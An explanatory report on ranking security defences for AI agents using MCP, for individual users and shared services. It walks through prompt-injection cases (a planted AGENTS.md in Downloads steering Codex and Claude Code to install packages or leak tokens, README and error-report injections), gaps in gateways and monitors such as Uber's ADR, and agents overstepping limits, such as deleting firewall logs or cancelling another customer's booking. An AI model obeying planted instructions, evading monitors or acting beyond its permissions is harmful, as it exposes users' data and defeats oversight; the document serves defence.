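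Those answers depend on the deployment. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, explains that the same kind of failure can justify very different controls in two deployments. Where the possible harm is minor, an organisation may accept more failures and use fewer controls. The report therefore describes possible controls without prescribing any, and leaves each organisation to weigh its exposure, the cost and whether the control applies. A leak between tenants, for example, cannot happen on a laptop with one user, but it may be the worst possible failure for the ticketing vendor.

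Security teams face the same problem with ordinary software flaws. *Orchestrated Vulnerability Management for Heterogeneous Networks* (2026) starts from CVSS, the standard severity score, then adjusts each flaw's priority for how likely attackers are to exploit it and for the system it affects.

### Who can stop each attack

Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, organise 49 attacks by who is in a position to stop them. They divide an MCP system into six layers:

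- the model and its developer
- the host application
- the client and its development kit
- the server and the tools it runs
- the transport
- the registry and the rest of the supply chain

Each attack has a primary defence layer, the earliest point at which someone has enough information and authority to prevent it. A secondary layer limits the harm if the primary one fails. For a rug pull, the primary defence is at the registry and approval stage. The secondary defence is in the host, because registry checks cover only what the author submits, and the harmful behaviour may begin later.

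This helps the support company divide responsibilities between itself and its suppliers. However, the company may not be able to act at the earliest point where an attack could be stopped, since it can't retrain the model or run the public registry. It then has to rely on the secondary layer or add its own early check, such as a list of approved servers.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues also compared the attacks with 13 defences. Most of the defences scan tool descriptions or monitor calls, and only two affect how the model chooses a tool. Few protect the transport or the way the host coordinates its tools. The researchers conclude that developers often place defences where tools are easiest to inspect, which may not be where they can reliably stop an attack.

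The general pattern is plausible, but the exact percentages are unreliable. According to the text, all but one of the defences have 0% coverage of the transport layer, but the summary table gives two of these 25%. The detailed table lists 11 of the 13 defences as covering tool poisoning, a registry-layer attack, but the summary table shows four with no coverage of that layer. The paper also describes the registry layer both as one of the best protected and as underdefended. "Coverage" means only that a defence is in a position to address an attack, and the researchers did not test whether it succeeds.

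The larger limitation for ranking is that they assigned the layers by ownership and trust, without using attack frequency or success rates. They recommend strengthening the host, transport and registry layers because existing products neglect them, but a given deployment may stand to lose more at a different layer. An employee whose servers all use stdio would gain little from better network security, even if few products provide it.

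### Risk scores depend on who sets them

Risk scores rank threats. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, which also reports the tests of the seven applications, scores 57 threats with DREAD, a method developed at Microsoft. DREAD rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability from 0 to 10 each, then adds the ratings for a score out of 50.

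| Threat | Score out of 50 | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 50 | Critical |
| Command injection | 47.5 | Critical |
| Tool poisoning | 46.5 | Critical |
| Access without a login | 44 | Critical |
| Excessive permissions | 21 | Medium |
| Data theft across repositories | 18.5 | Medium |
| Data exposure between tenants | 15 | Medium |

A shared service that worked down this list would leave tenant separation until near the end. A leak between tenants scores low partly because Huang and colleagues assumed that it would affect one user and be difficult or impossible to repeat. A fault in a service with a thousand business customers could affect all of them, but raising "affected users" to the maximum would only bring the score to 22.5, still in the medium band. DREAD adds its ratings, so ease of discovery counts as much as damage.

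The researchers also gave data theft across repositories a reproducibility score of zero, although Invariant Labs had demonstrated it with GitHub's official server. The researchers acknowledge that their scoring is subjective and may reflect their biases. They based some scores on another organisation's ranking of 25 MCP vulnerabilities, but this did not make the scores more specific to any deployment.

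Some scoring systems let users change the formula. *MCPThreatHive* (2026), a platform that collects information about MCP threats, multiplies the score by 1.20 for attacks that work through the model's interpretation of text. A threat with a base score of 6.0 out of 10 would rise to 7.2, which moves it from medium to high. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has a scoring system for AI agents that also includes a threat multiplier, as well as a factor for mitigations. A company can adjust these values to suit its deployment, but it needs evidence for the changes, because otherwise the score will only reflect its assumptions.

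### Threats covered and harm prevented

Another approach is to rank defences by how many kinds of attack each one covers. In *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, Acharya and Gupta (2026) checked 12 defences against a list of 23 kinds of attack. No defence covered more than 34% of the list. They proposed MCPShield, which combines access control, signed tool definitions, data-flow tracking and runtime rules. They calculated that it would cover 21 of the 23, or 91%.

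The 34% figure is for MCPSecBench, a set of security tests that does not itself protect anything. The best result for working protective software was 30%, for a filter called MCP-Guard. The 91% is theoretical because Acharya and Gupta have not built or tested MCPShield. They also count prompt injection through tools as covered, although they acknowledge that the design cannot deal with sophisticated injections that get past its checks.

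Even accurate counts would not measure the harm a defence prevents, because they give every threat the same weight. Suppose three threats cost a company 90, 5 and 5 units a year. A defence that stops the two smaller threats covers two-thirds of the threats but prevents only 10% of the loss, while one that halves the loss from the largest threat covers a third and prevents 45%.

### Starting from the harm

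*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) works backwards from the harm a particular organisation wants to avoid. The analyst first asks what would happen if someone disclosed each important asset, altered it or blocked access to it. They then trace every route through the system to that harm and estimate how likely each route is to succeed, given the controls already in place.

MATRA's main example resembles the support desk. A developer runs a booking business with the help of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that also reads customers' emails. A malicious customer who wants other customers' records has to mislead the agent and get the data out. MATRA rates each step by its easiest route and the whole attack by its harder step, since both steps have to succeed.

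Without a sandbox, the attack has the highest possible risk score, 9. Running the agent's commands in a container with no network access doesn't lower the score, because the agent can still leak the records through its chat replies or the email tool, which runs outside the container. If the container is kept, restricting email recipients and removing suspicious links from replies lowers the score to 3. The agent remains easy to mislead in all three setups because its job includes reading customers' emails.

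An accident can cause serious harm too. In another scenario, the agent writes a faulty database command during a routine request and corrupts the booking records. Giving the agent read-only access lowers that risk from 6 to 3.

MATRA relies on expert judgement for its likelihoods, and Van hamme and colleagues demonstrated it on only one agent. Its scores also rank risks without measuring how large they are. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) similarly multiplies likelihood and impact, each rated from 1 to 3, but uses the product only to look up a low, medium or high category. A score of 9 is worse than a score of 3, but not necessarily three times as bad, so a company cannot compare the difference between the scores with the price of a control.

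### Expected yearly loss

To make that comparison, the company can estimate an expected yearly loss for each threat:

expected yearly loss = incidents or attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) builds its estimates from the same kinds of quantities. The example below compares one person's computer with a service shared by many customers. All its figures are invented, and damage is in arbitrary units.

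| Deployment | Threat | Incidents or attempts per year | Chance of success | Damage | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user | Malicious package | 0.05 | 1 | 100 | 5 |
| One user | Prompt injection | 20 | 0.01 | 10 | 2 |
| One user | Leak between tenants | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Shared service | Malicious package | 0.01 | 1 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Shared service | Prompt injection | 2,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 20 |
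| Shared service | Leak between tenants | 0.05 | 1 | 1,000 | 50 |

A frequency of 0.05 means one incident every 20 years on average. The chance of success is 1 for packages and leaks because those rows include only incidents that cause harm. The service installs malicious packages less often because it reviews new software, but each package does more damage. It receives far more injection attempts because anyone can file a ticket, but each successful attempt does less damage because the service's tools expose only one customer's record.

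Suppose a sandbox cuts the loss from malicious packages by 80%, egress control cuts the loss from injection by 70%, and checks on tenant separation cut the loss from leaks by 90%.

| Control | Yearly saving for one user | Yearly saving for the shared service |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | 4 | 8 |
| Egress control | 1.4 | 14 |
| Tenant checks | 0 | 45 |

The user should start with the sandbox, and the service should start with tenant checks. Their full rankings are the reverse of each other. Each control is equally effective in both places, so the difference in order comes entirely from the deployments.

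### How far to trust the estimates

The user's ranking depends on one uncertain figure, the success rate of injections. If that rate is 5% instead of 1%, the expected loss from injections rises from 2 to 10, and egress control saves 7 a year, more than the sandbox. The ranking changes at a rate of about 2.9%. In published tests, researchers have found rates well above and well below that, depending on the model and the kind of work, so the user needs a test that resembles their own use.

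The service's first choice is less sensitive to errors in the estimated leak rate. Tenant checks save more than egress control as long as a leak would otherwise happen more often than about once in 64 years. The service may not know whether to expect one leak in 10 years or one in 30, but tenant checks rank first in either case.

A range for each figure is therefore more useful than a single number. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* has experts give ranges, then repeatedly draws values from them to estimate how uncertain the total is. A small company can instead recalculate with its lowest and highest plausible figures. If the order of the defences stays the same, the company doesn't need better data to decide.

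A company can count the tickets it receives and the records a tool can reach, but it can't count the injection attempts it fails to detect. Most published tests measure the chance that an attack succeeds, not how often attackers try. *Belief at Risk* (2026) suggests estimating a control's effectiveness by comparing incidents before and after its introduction, so a fall from ten to two would mean that it removed 80% of the risk. This could work for frequent events such as misdirected emails, but the invented user, who expects one malicious package in 20 years, would wait decades for a meaningful comparison and has to rely on tests of the sandbox instead. Any measured effectiveness may also decline as attackers adapt.

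### Cost and overlap

When the budget is limited, a control that saves less can be a better choice than one that saves more. Suppose tenant checks cost the service 10 units a year, egress control 5 and a sandbox 2. Each saves more than it costs, so the service should buy all three if it has enough money. With only 12 units to spend, it should choose tenant checks and the sandbox, which together save 53. Egress control saves more than the sandbox, but the service can't afford it alongside tenant checks.

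The drawbacks of a control include the staff time it takes and the work it prevents. A strict rule that blocks half of an agent's legitimate tasks may do more harm than the attacks it stops would have done. Some controls, such as removing a server that nobody uses, have almost no drawbacks, so a company can apply them immediately without calculating anything.

The company also can't add up the savings from several controls, because two controls may reduce the same loss. In the table, egress control reduces only the loss from injection, but it might also stop a malicious package from sending out stolen files. Suppose it halves the user's loss from packages. On its own, it would then save 2.5 from packages and 1.4 from injection, or 3.9 in total. Adding the sandbox's saving of 4 gives 7.9, which is more than the user's entire expected loss of 7. But the sandbox leaves a package loss of only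 1, so egress control would then save only 0.5 from packages, and the two controls together would save 5.9.

Controls can also reduce risk more together than separately. In the OpenClaw example, the sandbox did not lower the risk score until the developer closed the other routes by which data could leave. Judging each control separately would have ranked the sandbox last, even though the complete defence needed it. A company should therefore recalculate the ranking after choosing each control, and evaluate as a group any controls that block different routes out for the same data.

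Even this calculation assumes that controls fail independently. If one administrator account can switch off both the sandbox and egress control, an attacker who takes over that account defeats both, so the combined saving is smaller than calculated.

### Rare large losses

Two services can have the same expected loss of 50 units a year but face very different risks. One loses about 50 every year and can include that in its prices. The other usually loses nothing but has a 5% chance each year of losing 1,000, as in the example of a leak between tenants. Over ten years, it has about a 40% chance of at least one such loss. If it has only 500 units in reserve, a single leak could put it out of business.

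Public records can help a company judge how large such a loss might be. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, collects 31 public loss events. They include a projected $2.3 billion for the 2024 cyberattack on the payments company Change Healthcare and a $575 million settlement over the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax. The study uses these events only to check the possible size of losses. They were not insurance claims involving AI agents, and a list of famous disasters can't be used to estimate how often they happen.

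Because the frequency is so uncertain, a company can handle outside the ranking any loss it could not survive. It first decides how much it could afford to lose in one incident, then reduces any larger exposure, even if the expected yearly loss looks small. For example, the service could split its customers evenly among ten separate databases, so that one fault exposes 100 units of data instead of 1,000. If each database were a tenth as likely to leak as the original, the chance of a leak each year would stay about the same, but no single leak could use up the company's reserves. Insurance could cover part of the remaining loss, though it would not recover the customers' data.

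## Which defences come first on one person's computer?

Suppose a freelance web developer keeps her clients' code, her tax records and dozens of saved logins on one laptop. She also runs three AI tools on it: a coding agent, an assistant that sorts her email, and a program that organises her notes. Their local MCP servers can usually open anything she can. She has no security team to review new servers or notice when one misbehaves, so her defences must be easy to set up and work when she isn't paying attention.

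### Official advice for local servers

The Coalition for Secure AI considers the all-local pattern appropriate for development and personal use. The pattern is simple to set up and gives direct access to local tools, but it lacks central security controls and network separation. A server running on an ordinary laptop is also exposed to the laptop's risks of malware, harmful packages and theft. The coalition therefore warns that the pattern may be too weak for sensitive production data or for a server with several users.

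It strongly recommends stdio for local servers, because stdio rules out DNS rebinding, and it requires a sandbox. Under the Model Context Protocol guidance, hosts only "should" provide a sandbox, along with a way for the user to grant a server more access when needed, such as to a specific folder or a network connection.

The official guidance is stricter about installation, because the command that starts a server can itself be malicious. A host that offers one-click installation must show the exact command, warn that it runs code on the user's computer and may be dangerous, and wait for approval. It should also highlight risky parts of the command, such as a request for administrator rights or access to the folder that holds the user's login keys.

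This consent requirement covers only one-click installation, so the developer may see no dialog if she copies a server's settings from a website into a configuration file. Even when a dialog appears, the command it shows may only name a package to download and run. An accurate dialog for postmark-mcp, the package that secretly copied its users' email, would probably have shown nothing suspicious, so she still has to check who published a package before she approves the command.

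### How one vendor states its assumptions

HashiCorp makes Vault, which stores passwords, keys and other secrets, and an MCP server that connects agents to it. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* covers a server that runs on the user's computer, over stdio or HTTP. It lists five threats: false output from the model, prompt injection, tool poisoning, rug pulls, and tool shadowing, in which a malicious server overrides a trusted server's tool. It excludes weaknesses in the underlying AI model and its training data.

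A user can work out from this what she has to handle herself. The exclusion is reasonable because HashiCorp doesn't choose her model, but prompt injection and tool poisoning both exploit the model's weaknesses. HashiCorp advises users always to check a model's output before applying changes. Tool shadowing depends on which other servers she has connected, which HashiCorp can't control either.

The developer should therefore connect the Vault server to an agent that has no unreviewed servers, and give it access only to the secrets the task needs. If she later moved the server to a shared machine, HashiCorp's security model would no longer describe her setup.

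### What coding agents restrict by default

Two widely used coding agents differ in whether their sandbox is on by default. Claude Code's is off until the user turns it on, according to Anthropic's documentation. OpenAI's Codex had its sandbox on by default in June 2026, according to *Agent approvals & security* in the Codex documentation.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first start | Off | On |
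| What the sandbox covers | Shell commands and the programs they start | Commands that the model generates |
| Where commands can write | Once the sandbox is on: the working folder and a temporary folder | The current workspace, including temporary folders |
| Network access for commands | Once the sandbox is on: the user or a classifier reviews each new domain | Off |
| Sandbox on Windows without a Linux layer | None | Yes |

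Codex's defaults protect a user who never opens the settings. A Claude Code user can get similar limits by turning on the sandbox, but two other defaults weaken it. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it. If the sandbox blocks a command, the agent may retry the command outside the sandbox, subject to the usual approval rules. The user can switch off both behaviours.

Her MCP servers may also run outside either sandbox. Claude Code starts local servers outside its sandbox, with her full access. Anthropic suggests putting the servers and the agent behind one boundary by running the whole program in a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox software. OpenAI describes the Codex sandbox as a limit on commands from the model, so it may not cover a server that the host starts. Codex always asks before a tool call that the server has labelled destructive. This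 helps when a model misuses a legitimate server, but a malicious server's author can leave the label off.

Both products restrict writing more tightly than reading. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read her home folder unless she blocks it. Codex users can make particular files unreadable, such as those holding local secrets, while still letting the agent edit the project. For someone with saved logins on the same disk, this setting is worth the few minutes it takes.

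### Instructions planted in the Downloads folder

Developers often keep instructions for coding agents in a file named AGENTS.md in the project folder. Codex reads this file at the start of a session. Claude Code has its own version, CLAUDE.md. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) reports that since September Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md when a folder has no CLAUDE.md.

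On 22 October 2026 the security company Forever Security reported that it had found a malicious AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file contained instructions for Codex to install a harmful package, and the company's software blocked the installation before any code ran.

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* attributes the failure to two ordinary behaviours. A coding agent follows the instruction file in its working folder as though the user had written it, and a web page can save a file to Downloads without a click. An agent working in Downloads can therefore follow a stranger's instructions with the user's authority. Operating systems ask for approval before running a downloaded program, but not before an agent reads a downloaded text file.

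Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that Codex ran the program specified by the file in more than 90% of the researchers' attempts. Most of these tests used a harmless substitute for the malicious package. The researchers wrote a different file for Claude Code, intended to expose the user's login token, and it worked about half the time. They found Claude Code much harder to fool, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the files and their goals differed.

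Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, also reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. No one has independently confirmed its figures. If a customer is a whole company, it would be included in that half even if only one employee had done this once, and the share of individual users who do it would be much smaller.

Nobody knows how the file reached the customer's computer. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, stresses that the researchers showed a web page could deliver the file, but did not show that an attacker had used this method here. He also cites a test by the news site BleepingComputer in which Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but displayed a notification. Brave asked first.

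Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because the agents behaved as designed. Neither company commented on the research, according to *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code*, but both advise users to start agents in a project's own folder. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) separately found no public response from either company by 2 November.

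The makers could refuse to treat Downloads as a trusted folder, or require a person's approval whenever an agent tries to change its own settings, so the claim that there is nothing to patch goes too far. Codex already recommends read-only mode in folders without version control, which developers use to record changes, and most Downloads folders don't have it. Enforcing this recommendation in Downloads would probably make the attack harder.

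Users can already take several precautions:

- Start the agent in a specific project's folder, never in Downloads or the home folder.
- Read any instruction file that someone else wrote before the agent does.
- Set the browser to ask before it saves a file.
- Keep the sandbox and approval prompts on, and distrust any file that asks the agent to turn them off.

If an agent may have followed instructions in a planted file, the user has to delete the file, remove any MCP server or service address she doesn't recognise from the agent's settings, and then replace her login tokens. Any settings the agent changed will remain after the file is deleted and can affect later sessions in other folders. NVIDIA also recommends monitoring instruction files for unexpected changes. In a project under version control, developers can do this by reviewing the recorded changes before each session.

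### An order for one user

The following order is a judgement about what each defence requires and covers, and other orders are defensible. The developer should begin by installing few servers and checking where each one comes from. This takes only time, and no other step happens before a stranger's code runs on her laptop.

A source check can fail even when she does it well. On 29 October 2026, a tampered version of the Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* reports that it appeared under Anthropic's verified account and that Cursor put the number of affected users at 5,000 or fewer. An Anthropic employee wrote that someone had used access to Cursor's marketplace to upload it, and that Anthropic's own channels were unaffected. Anyone who checked the publisher's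 name would have seen the right one. Cursor updates extensions automatically by default, but a user who had turned this off and waited a day before updating would have avoided the harmful version.

The sandbox comes second because it limits what a server can do if it gets past the first check. In the Cursor case, part of the malicious code needed administrator rights, so it failed on most Windows and Mac computers. A sandbox similarly restricts access to files and network connections that an ordinary account could otherwise use. It should come before any work on credentials, because a server that can read the whole disk can collect the other credentials stored there.

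Choosing stdio usually takes one setting, so she can do it while she sets up the sandbox. It ranks third because it only keeps out other callers, such as a malicious web page, and does not protect against a harmful server or a misled model. If a server supports only HTTP, Model Context Protocol guidance recommends requiring a token or using a restricted channel between programs on the same computer.

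Narrow credentials come fourth. A sandbox protects the laptop, but a server with a token for her email or code repositories can still reach those accounts online. She should give each server its own token with the fewest permissions that work. This takes longer than the earlier steps because every service has its own settings page and some offer only broad permissions.

Limits on outgoing traffic belong partly to the second step. A tool that doesn't need network access should have none from the start, because file limits and network limits depend on each other. The fifth step, which takes longer, is to list approved destinations for tools that do need a connection. When OpenAI runs Codex internally, for example, it allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. A single user has to maintain such a list herself, and each new website or package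 source may interrupt her work until she adds it.

Approval comes last because it depends on her attention, and in Anthropic's study even professional testers refused few dangerous commands. She should leave approval prompts on from the first day but rely on them least. With the earlier steps in place, she can let routine work run in the sandbox without a prompt and save her attention for payments, deletions, messages to new recipients and changes to the agent's own settings.

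### When the order changes

A coding agent that opens unfamiliar repositories needs the sandbox first, because each new project exposes it to outside code, however carefully the developer chose her servers. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports tests in which instructions hidden in setup guides led agents to send out sensitive data in up to 85% of cases. That is the worst result, but following a setup guide is one of the most common jobs people give a coding agent. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN security programme in which a repository that looked clean put the user's credentials at risk.

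Google Cloud warns that opening or trusting a project can run an attacker's code through the project's normal automation. The whole agent therefore has to be inside the sandbox before she opens the repository, and her personal credentials should stay outside it. Restricting outgoing traffic moves up to second place. She could allow connections only to the package source that the project needs, although a harmful package could still come from there.

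For the email assistant, a file sandbox protects much less, because the valuable data is in an online account and anyone can send text to the assistant. Checking the server's source stays first, since the server handles all her mail. Narrow credentials move up to second. If her provider allows it, she can let the assistant read messages and write drafts but not send them. She then sends each message herself, which works as an approval step because she sees the finished text first. If the assistant must send messages itself, she should approve any that go to a new recipient.

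The same order suits other agents that read messages from strangers. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that researchers at the security company Tenet sent fake error reports to a service that developers' agents read, and that agents at more than 100 companies ran the researchers' test code. Those agents could run commands, so they would also need the sandbox.

The notes program normally reads only what the developer wrote, which makes prompt injection unlikely. Her main risks are a harmful server and an honest mistake. She should check the source, then confine the server to the notes folder with no network access. The server then needs no online credentials or list of approved destinations. A backup outside the sandbox moves up to third, because a bug in a legitimate server can destroy files permanently.

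| Tool | First | Second | Third | Adds little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent in unfamiliar repositories | Sandbox around the whole agent | Limits on outgoing traffic | Narrow credentials | Approval of routine commands |
| Email assistant | Source check | Permission to read and draft only | Approval before sending to new recipients | File sandbox, if the assistant can't run commands |
| Notes program | Source check | Sandbox without a network | Backup | Lists of approved destinations |

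A small change in how a tool is used can move it from one row to another. If the developer saves an article from the web in her notes, the program now reads a stranger's text. If the program has no network access, hidden instructions in that article could damage her notes but not send them to anyone. If she connected the program to her email to share notes with clients, she would need the email assistant's defences too. She can avoid much of this work by keeping the three tools in separate agents, so that a stranger's message is never in the same context as her clients' code.

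## Which defences come first for a company or a shared service?

Unlike the freelance developer, a company can have a security team review servers before staff use them, manage the settings on every laptop and control which connections leave its network. But it can also lose track of servers its staff have set up, and one badly configured server can expose every customer's records. A service shared by many companies also has to keep their records separate.

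### Four early steps for a company's own servers

Suppose the support company moves its database and email servers off staff laptops and onto its own infrastructure. Each server should first require a login that identifies both the staff member and the agent acting for her. Later steps depend on this one because a server must identify a caller before it can limit what that caller may do.

For convenience, some companies give all their staff the same key. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) explain in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that the logs then record every action under the same name, a leak from one laptop exposes the key for everyone, and replacing it means changing every user's settings. They recommend that staff sign in through the company's existing identity system, so that the company can withdraw one person's access without affecting anyone else's.

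Agents need identities too. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends a registry of trusted agents. Servers refuse any agent or key not in the registry, and the company regularly compares the registry with the agents running.

The second step is an inventory of approved servers. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends recording each server's version, owner and purpose, and the NSA recommends also recording patch history and known security problems. A named owner matters because someone has to install fixes or retire the server. The coalition also recommends searching for unapproved servers and having a procedure for completely removing retired servers.

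A company should add a login to any known server that holds customer records before it finishes its inventory, because finding every server takes time and the records would stay open in the meantime. It still needs the inventory, since it can't add a login to a server it doesn't know about.

An inventory protects the company only if staff can't easily bypass it. Errico and colleagues propose a private registry of reviewed servers, each fixed to one version, and a block on installation from public collections. The coalition suggests enforcing the list through device management software, which controls the settings on staff laptops.

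Narrow delegated access comes third. The agent should act with only the part of the staff member's authority that the task needs, and the server should check that authority at every call. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance shows why with an imagined support desk, where an agent that sorts tickets uses another company's scheduling component and the system authorises that component only once, at start-up. An attacker who takes over the component can rely on that authorisation to use account-management functions, then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

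This step takes longer than the first two because many servers give a user either full access or none. In Errico and colleagues' example, the finance team should see revenue forecasts and engineers should see server logs, but a general database tool shows both teams all of it. The company may need single-purpose tools here too, such as one that returns the revenue for a chosen month.

Network limits come fourth. They restrict who can reach a server and where the server can send data. In the imagined support desk example, a barrier between the ticket agent and the billing agent could have kept the attacker away from refunds. The NSA suggests grouping tools into zones by the sensitivity of their data, so that a weather tool is separate from a tool for health records. The company needs the inventory first to know which connections each server requires.

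A sandbox was the second priority for the freelance developer's laptop. It is less urgent for servers that the company wrote itself and keeps off staff computers, but a server from an outside author still needs a sandbox before it first runs.

### What a central gateway can enforce

Applying these rules separately to thirty servers is laborious, and someone will probably forget one. The company can instead send its MCP traffic through a gateway, a program that sits between the staff's AI applications and the servers. In Errico and colleagues' design, the gateway does several jobs:

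- It shows each user only the tools approved for her role.
- It withholds a new tool until an administrator has reviewed it, and tells the user why the call failed.
- It limits how many calls each person can make.
- It scans calls and results for passwords and personal data, which it can mask or block.
- It records every call and result.

Withholding new tools is useful because a remote server can add one at any time. If the ticketing vendor adds a tool that deletes tickets, most hosts will make it available to the model immediately.

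A gateway adds a step to every call, and all the company's agents may stop working if it fails. The company has to decide in advance whether to let calls through unchecked during a failure. That may be acceptable for a tool that reads public documentation, but not for refunds or customer records. The gateway is also an attractive target for attackers because it handles data from every connected server.

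Errico and colleagues work for the vendors Vanta, MintMCP and Darktrace, and their paper doesn't measure how much the design slows agents down or how many attacks it stops. The NSA is more cautious about security proxies that parse MCP messages. It considers them limited and immature, and advises care when they handle sensitive data.

### What a gateway cannot see

A gateway can inspect only the traffic that passes through it. That excludes a coding agent's built-in commands, which don't use MCP, and calls to stdio servers on employees' laptops. Users can bypass the gateway unless the company also blocks unapproved local servers and direct connections, though Errico and colleagues write that users cannot bypass it.

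A gateway also usually receives no information about why an agent made a call. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ADR* that tool calls arrive without the user's request or the model's reasoning. A call that reads a customer's record looks the same whether a staff member's request or a hidden instruction in a ticket prompted it. They suggest adding a field for this context to MCP messages. The host would have to fill it in, because a misled model could give a false reason.

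A gateway also can't follow a call into the server, so it could have missed the hidden recipient that postmark-mcp added.

### How Uber monitors its agents

Agentic AI Detection and Response (ADR), a system developed at Uber, collects some of this missing information from employees' computers. By the time of the study, Uber had used ADR for more than ten months. The system had reached over 7,200 computers and was processing more than 10,000 agent sessions a day.

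A small program on each MacBook reads the session files of the coding agents Cursor, Cline and Claude Code. It reconstructs the user's request, the model's reasoning and each tool call with its result, and records which servers and software packages the agent had available. It runs once an hour and takes about 0.2 seconds.

A language model then screens the sessions and closes the clearly harmless ones. A second model investigates the rest and can look up a tool's source code, known attack methods and the company's policies. Human analysts review the resulting alerts.

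Li, Hu and colleagues tested ADR and three other detectors on 93 tasks from AgentDojo and on their own benchmark, which has 302 tasks and 133 MCP servers.

| Detector | Own benchmark: attacks found (of 42) | Own benchmark: false alarms (of 260) | AgentDojo: attacks found (of 38) | AgentDojo: false alarms (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | 38 | 3 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 32 | 3 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 27 | 8 |
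| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 37 | 21 |

ADR found two-thirds of the attacks in its developers' benchmark without a false alarm. It may have led there partly because the same team designed both the detector and the test. ALRPHFS came much closer to ADR on AgentDojo, which other researchers built.

ADR's detection rate on the researchers' benchmark fell from 67% to 57% when the second model had no access to source code. Sending every session to the second model raised the rate to about 80%, but produced two false alarms and increased the cost per task from 2.4 to 3.1 cents. A company with enough analysts to handle the extra alerts can therefore choose to catch more attacks.

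ADR detected all nine attacks that bypassed security controls or disrupted operations, but only one of the five that abused an agent's permissions. Five cases are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but the result is plausible because an agent that misuses a permission makes calls that look much like its normal work. Monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for limiting agents' permissions.

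In daily use, Uber's analysts judged 49% of ADR's alerts to be false, 34% to be genuine, and 17% to be correct but harmless, mostly because Uber's own security testers had triggered them. The 49% is consistent with the benchmark result because it is the share of alerts that were false, not the share of harmless sessions that raised an alert, and real attacks are rare. A test with 260 harmless tasks also can't rule out a false alarm rate of 1%, or about 100 in 10,000 harmless sessions. The study doesn't report how many alerts Uber received, and nobody knows how many real attacks raised no alert.

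The most common genuine alerts concerned passwords, keys and other credentials. ADR found hundreds that someone had accidentally shared outside Uber's network. There were too many alerts to review by hand, and ADR could only report leaks, often after the credential had already left. Uber therefore added a simple check that looks for text resembling a credential and can block a prompt before it reaches the agent. Of the 212 distinct items the check flagged, 206 were real credentials, though this doesn't show how many it missed.

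### Logs that an agent cannot change

Monitoring ranks below the four early steps because it often detects harm only after it has happened. The company should still start keeping logs at once, since it can't recreate them after an incident. The NSA recommends recording each call's exact parameters and the identities involved, and the Coalition for Secure AI also recommends recording the prompt that led to the call.

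These logs can contain almost anything customers and staff have written. Uber removes secrets from its records where possible, gives access only to security staff and keeps them for 13 months.

An agent must not be able to erase the evidence of its own actions. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and can change files throughout a computer. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, even though the employee isn't allowed to delete logs. The guidance recommends storing logs where agents cannot write to them, and holding any request to delete them until a person approves it.

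### Agents that work unattended

If the support assistant answers tickets overnight, nobody is there to approve an email or stop a refund. Limiting the assistant's access then becomes the most urgent step after the login, because its permissions have to block actions that a person would have refused.

Under the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. They classify each action by its possible impact, its likelihood and whether someone can reverse it. The agent needs prior approval for any high-impact action, so an unattended assistant has to leave it until someone can approve it. For example, the assistant could prepare and queue refunds, while a separate account that it cannot use makes the payments.

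The next defence is to limit the remaining actions in ordinary code. The company could cap how many emails the assistant may send in an hour and how many customer records it may open in a night. Network limits follow, then monitoring that can stop the agent automatically. Hourly collection, as at Uber, would be too slow for this, because an assistant that handles one ticket a minute could send 60 wrong emails between two collections. In a July follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists live monitoring, alerts for unusual behaviour and ways to halt an agent.

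The joint guidance also recommends that an agent stop and pass uncertain cases to a person. For actions with moderate stakes, it suggests approval by several agents. This is a weaker check than a person's approval if the agents all read the same ticket, because the same hidden instruction could mislead them all.

An unattended agent can cause harm without any attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that reserved gym classes outside the permitted booking period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. The booking system could have refused both changes if it had enforced its own rules at each request.

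The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends increasing an agent's autonomy in stages and reducing it again after failures. The support company could first have the assistant draft replies for staff to send. If the drafts prove reliable, it could let the assistant reply on its own overnight, first to simple questions about opening hours and later to questions about an order's status.

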